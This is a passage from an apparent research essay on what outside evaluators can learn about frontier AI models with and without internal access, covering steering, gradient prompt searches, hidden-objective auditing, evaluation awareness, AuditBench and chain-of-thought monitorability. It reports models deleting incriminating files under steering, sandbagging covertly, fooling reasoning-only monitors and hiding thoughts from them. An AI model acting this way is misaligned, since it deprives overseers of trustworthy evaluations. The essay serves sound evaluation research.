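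These labels are a weak point. Anthropic compared an early training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 with the final model and ranked the features that had become more active on various tests. "Fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of the tests, but the same lists included features for word fragments and for colons in data files. On a test about financial crimes, the top feature was labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay". It may respond to role play in general, but we can't tell from the label.

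An autoencoder also never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and it could miss the part that matters. Anthropic found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training. It rightly didn't treat this as proof that there was no deception, and called the experiments "far from airtight".

### Steering

Steering changes the activations while the model is running:

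$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a vector that is supposed to represent some concept, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to add it. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the concept. The later layers use the altered numbers, and the evaluator compares the resulting answer with the one the model gives without the change.

The vector can come from a feature in a sparse autoencoder or from a pair of contrasting prompts. For example, Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.5 on "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", recorded the activations at the last token of each, and subtracted one set from the other:

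$$v = h_{\text{fictional}} - h_{\text{real}}$$

Subtracting this vector during a test should push the model towards treating the scenario as real. If its behaviour changes, the evaluator has some evidence that the concept affects the behaviour, which a probe can't provide.

Steering can also damage the model. If it is too weak, nothing happens, and if it is too strong, the model writes gibberish. At intermediate strengths, the model may remain fluent but reason less well, so that a harmful action is a mistake rather than the expression of a hidden tendency. A good experiment therefore also steers with random vectors of the same size. If those cause just as much bad behaviour, the behaviour cannot be attributed to the concept being steered.

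Comparing $v$ with random vectors doesn't test whether $v$ contains more than one concept. A vector meant to represent "this is a test" might also partly represent "behave ethically", in which case subtracting it would make any model behave worse. Anthropic couldn't definitively rule this out, though it noted that its contrasting prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour.

### Searching for bad inputs with gradients

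An ordinary user can't steer a model, so a developer may reasonably ask whether bad behaviour under steering could ever happen in practice. Gradient-guided search avoids this objection because its output is a prompt, which anybody could send. The evaluator picks an output $y$ that the model shouldn't produce and defines a loss that falls as the output becomes more likely after prompt $x$:

$$L(x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

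A typical search then goes as follows:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input.
2. Estimate how much each possible replacement would change the loss. Replacing embedding $e_i$ with $e'$ changes it by roughly $(e' - e_i) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L$.
3. Try the most promising replacements on the model and keep the best.
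4. Repeat until the model produces the output or the computing budget runs out.

If the evaluator can change 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, there are two million possible single-token replacements. Trying them all would take two million runs, but one gradient is enough to rank them by estimated effect.

Casper and colleagues argue that a model that withstands white-box attacks deserves more confidence than one that has withstood only weaker attacks. Tlaie and Farrell write that auditors can also use gradients to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and to measure how much each part of an input influenced a decision.

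These searches often fail because they optimize for the wrong target. A convenient target is a prompt that makes the model begin with something like "Sure, I can help with that", but the model may still refuse after that opening. When Anthropic's testers wrote it into Sonnet 4.5's answers to harmful requests, the model immediately switched to a refusal. A search with this target could therefore reach a very low loss without producing anything harmful. The estimates in step 2 can also be poor, because gradients are accurate only for small changes and swapping a whole token is a big one. As a result, a search can get stuck even when a successful prompt exists.

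### Four teams and a hidden objective

In all the examples so far, the evaluators knew what they were looking for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective without being told what it was.

Researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models would score highly. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

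Four teams then looked for anything concerning in the model, without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to get past the model's concealment, and analysis of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

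The winners had the training data as well as the weights, so their success doesn't show that the weights made the difference. The data included documents describing the errors the model was exploiting, and a team could learn most of the answer by finding those documents, which doesn't require the weights. An auditor who had the training data but could only prompt the model might notice too much chocolate in its recipes, search the data for "chocolate", and work out the rest.

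Even the success of the sparse autoencoders may be partly due to access to the training data. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it, and if those passages come from the training data, the autoencoder is partly a tool for searching that data. To separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the data, the experiment would have needed one team with only the weights and another with only the data.

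I suspect the game overstates how useful training data would be for finding an objective that arose by accident. A model with such an objective probably wouldn't have been trained on documents explaining what was wrong with it.

The study also involved only one model and four teams, so later work such as AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours, matters for comparing tools.

### When the model recognises a test

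The strongest current case for access to internals comes from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Evaluators can't easily fix this by sending more prompts, because the model may recognise those as tests too.

In an early example, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 52,000 prompts from staged scenarios in which it could, for instance, blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It acted deceptively twice. Earlier Claude models had done much worse, but Sonnet 4.5 was also much more likely to consider that it might be in a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the low rate of deception.

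An evaluator with black-box access could discard the transcripts in which the model mentions a test and look at the rest. This works reasonably well for the financial crimes test, where Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested only 10% of the time. On a set of 50 prompts about sabotaging research, it mentioned this every time, so the evaluator would have no transcripts left. The approach also assumes that a model always writes down its suspicion that it is being tested.

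Anthropic therefore examined the model's internal states. Features for fake, fictional and machine-generated content were more active on the staged scenarios in the final model than in the early snapshot. For one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so they couldn't have been reacting to the model's own remarks about tests. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at identifying tests when asked to. Anthropic interprets the evidence to mean that the model could already recognize tests early on, and that training made this recognition more prominent.

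Another of its methods needs only logits, from two versions of a model. It exaggerates whatever has changed between them:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the new model, and $\alpha = 1$ doubles its difference from the old one. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 produced more remarks about tests, and in one scenario the amplified model pointed out a contrivance that the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned. This hints that the ordinary model recognized the contrivance without saying so. But amplification also made the model blunter, so the extra remarks may partly reflect a greater tendency to speak up.

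### Suppressing the signal and testing again

To find out whether the recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed it by steering and ran the tests again. It subtracted ten features from the sparse autoencoder and four vectors from contrasting prompts, one at a time, at every token. It discarded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. The table shows how often the models took a misaligned action, such as deleting evidence of their own misconduct.

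| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The rise to 8–9% is probably real. Anthropic repeated the test of staged temptations with ten random features, which would be about a thousand runs, and saw no misaligned actions at all. Most of the vectors had smaller effects, between 0% and 5%, and these are harder to interpret. If a model misbehaves on none of 100 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, since

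$$(1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 0.05$$

On the sabotage test, a single bad transcript counts for 2% of the result. The random features are also a weaker control for the contrast vectors than for the autoencoder features, because they matched the strength of the autoencoder features but not that of the contrast vectors, which varied in size.

Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. This seems fair, since the steered model still behaved better than Sonnet 4. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4, so later training seems to have improved the model in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests.

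Longer simulated conversations gave similar results. In one, Sonnet 4.5 ran a mining operation and learned that toxic runoff was reaching nearby villages. It normally called the scenario a test and refused to take part, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept maximising production. The steered model generally went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios more often, but it didn't start pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. That would be less sinister than a plan to fool the evaluators, but it would still make the test results too optimistic if the model gets no such reminder in real use.

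One transcript shows how hard it is to tell whether steering has revealed a model's tendency or damaged the model. The scenario gave Sonnet 4.5 a chance to delete incriminating files without leaving a record. The unsteered model refused and didn't mention a test. The steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files, without writing any reasoning about whether it should. Perhaps the unsteered model refused because it recognized the test without saying so. But unsteered models that misbehave usually reason about it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have degraded the model's reasoning.

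Anthropic also tested whether the features, left unaltered, could predict which answers would be misaligned. It used ten answers from the earlier snapshot to each of the 100 staged temptations. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the predictions were better than chance but weak, so the features explain only a small part of why the model behaved well on one occasion and badly on another.

No one knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved if it had treated the scenarios as real, which is what these experiments try to estimate. Researchers can get closer to a known answer by training models to act differently under evaluation, as Hua and colleagues have done. If steering makes such a model behave as it does outside tests, the method has passed a fair test, although, as with the password locks, a deliberately trained difference may be unusually easy to remove.

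### Results from 2026

Anthropic has continued these experiments on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It suppressed that model's evaluation awareness during behavioural audits, tests of deception and sycophancy, and a test of biology knowledge. It found modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere.

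One innocent explanation for this is that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects attempts at misuse. If so, it would do the same with real users. Suppressing the signal would then remove a working safeguard, and the steered result would overstate how badly the model behaves in real use. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thinks this shouldn't be very difficult to test. A first test could compare the signal on real attempts at misuse with the signal on staged ones.

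thezvi also notes that steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often without doing much to its unspoken awareness. This is a serious limitation. If the steered model still recognises the test and merely stops saying so, its good behaviour tells us little about what it would do in a situation it took to be real.

The pattern was much the same for Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being evaluated made it cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The steered model still did better than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Readings of its internals showed awareness in about 29% of audit transcripts. The summary suggests that behaviour in the other transcripts is a more reliable guide, but that is true only if the readings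 catch most of the awareness.

In June, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. The difference in representations may not mean that the model had concluded it was in a test. Tests and real conversations also differ in length, style and subject, and a classifier could separate them on those grounds alone.

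By July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 included white-box analysis in its section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and the related model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. To measure this awareness from the models' internal states as well, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript and a judge score the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the awareness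 to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These scores don't measure how evaluation awareness changed the model's choices. cheema (2026) makes this criticism in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, having found little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size in the system card. The criticism seems right, because a 43% rate is compatible both with a model that becomes slightly more polite under test and with one that would behave far worse outside it. A judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice is also weaker evidence than an experiment in which removing the awareness changes the choice.

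Anthropic made all these measurements on its own models. An outside evaluator limited to sending prompts could not check the 43% figure or run the missing experiment.

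## How much can be learned from outside the model

An evaluator who can't see inside a model can do much more than ask it questions. The developer can provide a helpful-only version, switch off the classifiers that screen prompts and answers, show the full chain of thought, and let the evaluator give the model tools and days to work. Charnock and colleagues count all of this as black-box access. The argument that outside testing is often enough should refer to this kind of testing, since plain questions and answers are easy to improve on.

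### What a well-equipped outsider can do

Refusals are the easiest problem to fix, because evaluators can test a helpful-only model instead of guessing at the answers a model refused to give. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat. Astra scored 63% and experts scored 80%. But Astra had declined to answer some questions fully, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, its score rose to 90%. Whether Astra beat the experts therefore depended on how about 16 questions were scored. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before release, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give 38 out of 44 here, or 86%, which assumes the refused questions were no harder than the others.

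A helpful-only model can also rule out refusals as the cause of a low score. On a test of predicting how viruses interact with their hosts, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.42, both far below OpenAI's threshold of 0.75. The low score must have some other cause, such as poor elicitation, sandbagging or a lack of ability.

Switching off the classifiers lets evaluators see the model's own answers, and SecureBio ran its capability tests this way. Evaluators have to switch the classifiers back on to test the product customers will use.

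Single questions also can't show whether a model can finish a long job. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. They gave it source code, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that share the work). They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working exploit, though the experts then found that their build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Twelve hours later Astra had adapted the exploit to the official release. An outside evaluator could run the same test without fine-tuning the model or seeing its activations.

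The number of attempts also affects what an evaluation finds. If a model succeeds at a task one time in 20, ten attempts have a 40% chance of including a success, while 50 attempts have a 92% chance. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, gave it ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The number of scenarios solved at least once matters more than the average if an attacker can keep trying without being caught.

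Finally, evaluators can read the full record of what the model did, which sometimes shows that it succeeded in a different way than it appeared to. In one exploit test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, remembered a different published flaw, and used that instead. OpenAI built a new set of exploit tests from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so that memory would help less. In a biology test, early versions of the model used the name of a software setting to work out how many correct answers to expect.

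These measures deal with refusals, short tasks, bad luck and many faulty tests. They don't reveal an ability that the model hides well, behaviour that depends on a trigger nobody tries, or abilities an attacker could add by training the model. They also don't stop the model from recognising a test. OpenAI acknowledges some of these limits, describing its capability results as lower bounds that fine-tuning or better prompting might raise.

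### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that outside methods can compete with interpretability. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some were obvious, like constant flattery, while others appeared only in certain situations, like favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

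The researchers implanted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, using either conversations that displayed it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool or set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers compared 13 set-ups and ran each one 16 times on every suspect model, for a total of 896 investigations per set-up.

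Three of the outside tools change the format of the prompt. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message. Text completion removes the chat format and asks the model to continue raw text. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
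|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The internals-based tools included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. None did as well overall as the scaffolded tools that worked from outside the model. On the easiest models to audit, the internals-based tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%, while scaffolded text completion reached 87%. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, the internals-based tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

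This is a good result for outside testing, but the comparison wasn't entirely even. Three of the five internals-based tools gave the investigator a fixed report on the same 50 prompts and accepted no instructions, whereas the scaffolded tools accepted hints and ran new prompts each time. None of the tools let the investigator fine-tune the model or use gradients to search for prompts.

Text completion also had an advantage on models trained on documents describing their own hidden behaviour, because a model continuing raw text may reproduce those documents. A developer wouldn't normally have written such documents about a flaw it didn't know about. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

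On the other hand, the poor performance of the internals-based tools is more striking because these models should have suited them. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, and a flaw that developed gradually might be harder to see.

"Black-box" also covers different levels of access here. Sheshadri and colleagues compare their chat-only condition to the access most commercial interfaces offer, but the three best tools need more control over the prompt format. A developer can provide this control without exposing any activations, and evaluators should probably ask for it before they ask for a sparse autoencoder.

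### Why a good tool may not help

The researchers also tested each tool without the investigator. They ran it on fixed prompts and asked a language model that knew the hidden behaviour whether the output was strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the investigator, who had to find the behaviour without knowing the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found several reasons for it.

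The investigator never tried unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often wrote an opening that the model would probably have produced anyway.

Other tools distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort looking into them. When it had results from Petri, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and missed behaviours it would normally have found.

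The investigator could also see a clue without understanding it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the answer, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With a different model, features about regulation prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy, and it found the model's bias in eight of 16 attempts, compared with one of 16 using chat alone. With scaffolded prefilling, it found the same bias 15 times.

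A stronger investigator might close some of this gap. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study appeared, and human teams had used sparse autoencoders successfully in the hidden-objectives game. But a developer can't assume that supplying another tool will help an evaluator learn more.

### Relying on the chain of thought

The chain of thought is probably the most useful thing that a developer can add to ordinary prompt access. It may show whether a wrong answer came from a mistake, a refusal or a decision to fail. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give five conditions for relying on it:

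1. The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks.
2. People can read the reasoning.
3. The reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.
4. A monitor, meaning a person or program that checks for trouble, catches harmful behaviour in it.
5. Reading it adds something to watching the model's actions.

Evaluators need the raw reasoning text to check any of this, and ordinary customers often don't get it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May OpenAI's interface returned only summaries of the reasoning, while Anthropic's could return the full text but omitted it by default for some models. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

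OpenAI published detailed results with its September warning that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the release, quotes figures showing that, in reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about what to write in its chain of thought 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.5 had done so only 1.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then answered correctly.

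Astra could do this partly because it needs less written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested it on competition maths problems without written reasoning, and estimated that it could solve half of those that take a person about 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) had found that this time horizon was doubling roughly every year across a wider range of tasks, with a median forecast of 25 minutes by 2030. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, but Astra's result suggests that progress may be faster than forecast.

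A model's design may also affect how much outsiders can learn. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about later models that might extend the technique. An evaluator can't easily discover such a design from the model's answers, so Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders details of the architecture along with the raw reasoning.

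How much this weakens outside testing depends on what the evaluator is looking for. Sabotage usually requires actions. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a copy of its systems without being noticed, Astra often fooled monitors that read only its reasoning, but almost never fooled a sensitive monitor that also saw its actions. However, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports OpenAI's finding that even monitors with the full context usually had a much harder time with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, so monitoring actions as well doesn't completely solve the problem.

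Sandbagging is much harder to catch, because a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide this, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Part of OpenAI's normal monitoring system had access to the full record and caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

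Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they don't show that it sandbags on its own. OpenAI also found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. However, in a separate test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a forbidden target but didn't ask it to hide anything. Telling Astra that its reasoning was being monitored still made it write less and made its misconduct harder to detect.

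OpenAI is somewhat reassured that Astra seems unable to hide complex reasoning. When OpenAI asked Astra to solve difficult maths problems secretly while writing software, a monitor looking for the maths always found it. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that misconduct may not need much incriminating reasoning. For example, someone planning a revolution can write train times in a notebook without mentioning the revolution. This objection seems right, though the maths result is still evidence against the worst case, in which harmless-looking text conceals a whole plan.

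Davies and Bearman report concerns similar to OpenAI's from Anthropic about its most powerful models, and from Google DeepMind about Gemini 4 Argon, although that model's reasoning remained legible. Evaluators should still ask for the raw chain of thought, since any admission of misbehaviour in it is useful evidence. But a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is now much weaker evidence that the model behaved well, and OpenAI says auditors need methods that go beyond reading it.

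### Whether access is the main constraint

A sceptic of deeper access could accept all this and still say that evaluators more urgently need time, since they often have too little to use the access they already have. Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build software around the model or repeat tests that failed. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't complete its tests of how well Astra evades monitors during long tasks, and said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

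Expertise may matter just as much. In AuditBench, text completion led to success 58% of the time with scaffolding and about 35% without it. Both versions had the same access to the model, so using that access better raised the success rate by about 23 percentage points, far more than the internals-based tools did even on the easiest models.

Evaluators also need tests they can repeat. Human auditing games are hard to repeat because the players learn the answers. AuditBench doesn't have this problem. When its researchers found that faulty training data had taught some of their models to write the user's replies as well as their own, they corrected the data, retrained the models and reran all the experiments. With a commercial model, repeating a test requires continued access to the same version, which developers often replace. Sometimes even basic access is missing. According to *Astra is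 hard to monitor*, OpenAI doesn't offer the public a mode without written reasoning, so other researchers can't repeat the institute's maths test.

These are good arguments for giving evaluators more time and better tools, but they don't show that deeper access can wait. Charnock and colleagues say the different kinds of access can't fully replace one another. A hidden trigger may be very hard to find with prompts, even if the evaluator has all the training data. More time won't help much with evaluation awareness or well-hidden sandbagging either.

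Deeper access can also save time. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer to a question 70% of the time. To estimate this by sampling, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, an evaluator needs

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.02^2} = 525$$

answers. With token probabilities, the evaluator can read the figure from a single run, as long as the model answers without reasoning first. Fine-tuning can save even more, as it did when it exposed Cedar in the sandbagging game.

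Interpretability takes time to do well, so an evaluator with one week would probably gain more from a helpful-only model, raw reasoning and control over the prompt format than from full activations. Fine-tuning should have a higher priority than activations because it can be cheap and, unlike the other measures, it addresses sandbagging.

### When one success is enough

Some claims can be verified without deeper access. Irregular found that Astra could exploit previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Once someone has confirmed that such an exploit works, interpretability can't add certainty that the model can produce one. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, based on benchmarks and demonstrations like these.

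The same methods give much weaker support for the claim that a model is not dangerous. OpenAI decided that Astra was below Critical in biology because it missed the thresholds on all four current tests for that level. This assumes that the low scores reflect low ability, yet OpenAI doubts that it could catch covert sandbagging. On an older protein test, which OpenAI was retiring, both Astra and its helpful-only version scored zero, while the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. The explanation may well be harmless, but outside testing has no good way to rule out sandbagging. To check, an evaluator could fine-tune Astra on a few correct answers and see whether its score jumps.

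The table lists the least access that could support each kind of claim. It builds on Charnock and colleagues' classification, but the pairings are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Claim | Least access that could support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | Prompts, tools and enough attempts, with a helpful-only version if it refuses | The model may have remembered the answer or exploited a fault in the test |
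| The safeguards can fail | The product as customers receive it | The harmful answer may be incorrect or useless |
| The model sometimes misbehaves | Prompts and a full record of its actions | The test may be unrealistic |
| People who can only send prompts are unlikely to get dangerous help | A helpful-only version, classifiers on and off, and several weeks | Someone may find a better prompt |
| Monitors can rely on the written reasoning | Raw chain of thought, records of actions and details of the architecture | The model may write differently when it expects monitoring |
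| A low score reflects low ability | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own examples | Good examples may not exist |
| An attacker with the weights can't restore removed knowledge | Unrestricted fine-tuning, including the choice of loss function | The attacker may have more skill or money |
| Good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising the test | Activations and steering | Steering may damage the model or leave some of the recognition in place |
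| The model has no hidden objective or trigger | Full white-box access and the training data | Every method may have missed it |
| The developer's own results are accurate | Full test reports, transcripts and the same version of the model | The developer's tests may be poor |

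## What deeper access can expose

Developers often restrict access because an evaluator who can fine-tune a model or read its activations might learn secrets they have spent heavily to protect or, in the worst case, take the model itself. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions from developers, since a test is much less useful once the developer has seen them. Some tests are also dangerous to run, as several organisations discovered in 2026 when models under test attacked real systems.

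### What a developer could lose

A taskforce at the think tank RUSI held three workshops in late 2025 on what could go wrong when outsiders get access to closed models. It heard from 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluation organisations. Google supported the work, so a company with secrets to protect helped to pay for it, although the taskforce wants to make access safer, not to reduce it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the risks into seven categories:

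- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, either by copying the weights or by distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone changes the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets round the safeguards without changing the model.
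- Accidental exposure: someone reveals sensitive information by mistake.
- Credential compromise: an attacker steals the password or key that an evaluator uses.
- Access persistence: an evaluator's access still works after the evaluation has ended, and somebody exploits it.

Many of these risks require neither skill nor malice from the evaluator. Tlaie and Farrell rank threats to remote evaluations by the capability and intent each requires. Government spies who steal weights through an unknown software flaw rank highest on both scales, and a person who accidentally posts an access key publicly ranks lowest.

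The best-known real case is the leak of Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors and weak protections. It could also count as theft, since somebody presumably uploaded the files on purpose. If researchers had only been able to use the model on Meta's servers, a careless or disloyal researcher would have had no copy of the weights to leak.

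Of the taskforce's examples, only the LLaMA leak involved a model that outsiders had special permission to study. The others include a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets and OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek may have distilled its models through ordinary customer access. So there is little public evidence that evaluators are a major source of leaks. But few evaluators have had deep access, so they have had few opportunities to leak anything important.

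Hurel and colleagues also rated how much each kind of access would help with each kind of attack. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without the access, "medium" means the access helps but isn't the main means, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows some of their ratings, with a dash where they gave none.

| Access to | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure |
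|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, reading only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Even prompt access carries some risk, and Hurel and colleagues want precautions at every level of access. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous, because an attacker could use it to alter the model's behaviour directly. The danger is smaller if the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy and the developer deletes it afterwards, because a backdoor in that copy never reaches a customer.

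The evaluator could still misuse the copy. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. Evaluators who can study the safety filters may also learn how to bypass them. Those who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

The matrix is less useful for deciding exactly how much access to give. It puts reading the weights and reading activations in the same row, but someone who can read all the weights can copy the model, which isn't possible from one layer's activations on a few thousand prompts. The ratings also reflect how much access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

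Stolen credentials and forgotten accounts make every other risk worse at every level of access. The standard remedies are multifactor authentication, hardware security keys, and credentials that expire automatically.

### What an evaluator could lose

When an evaluator sends a question to a closed model, the developer's servers have to read it to answer it, so the developer could keep a copy. Some developers promise certain customers that they will retain no data, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say it is unclear whether evaluators get this promise or could check that the developer keeps it.

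If test questions end up in training data, the next model may do well because it was trained on the answers. A developer could cause this unintentionally by training on logs without removing the evaluator's prompts. The creators of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set, because they thought using commercial interfaces risked leaking the questions. In fields such as cybersecurity, the questions may contain dangerous information, so a leak could do harm beyond spoiling the test.

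Evaluators may want to hide their methods as well as their questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare AI testing to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the cars' software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and let the emissions controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect the test, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place. It also controls which version of the model the evaluator reaches, so it could supply a better-behaved one.

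Bucknall and colleagues call the conflict a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_M$ what the owner requires from the evaluator. $P_E$ and $R_E$ are the same things for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing$$
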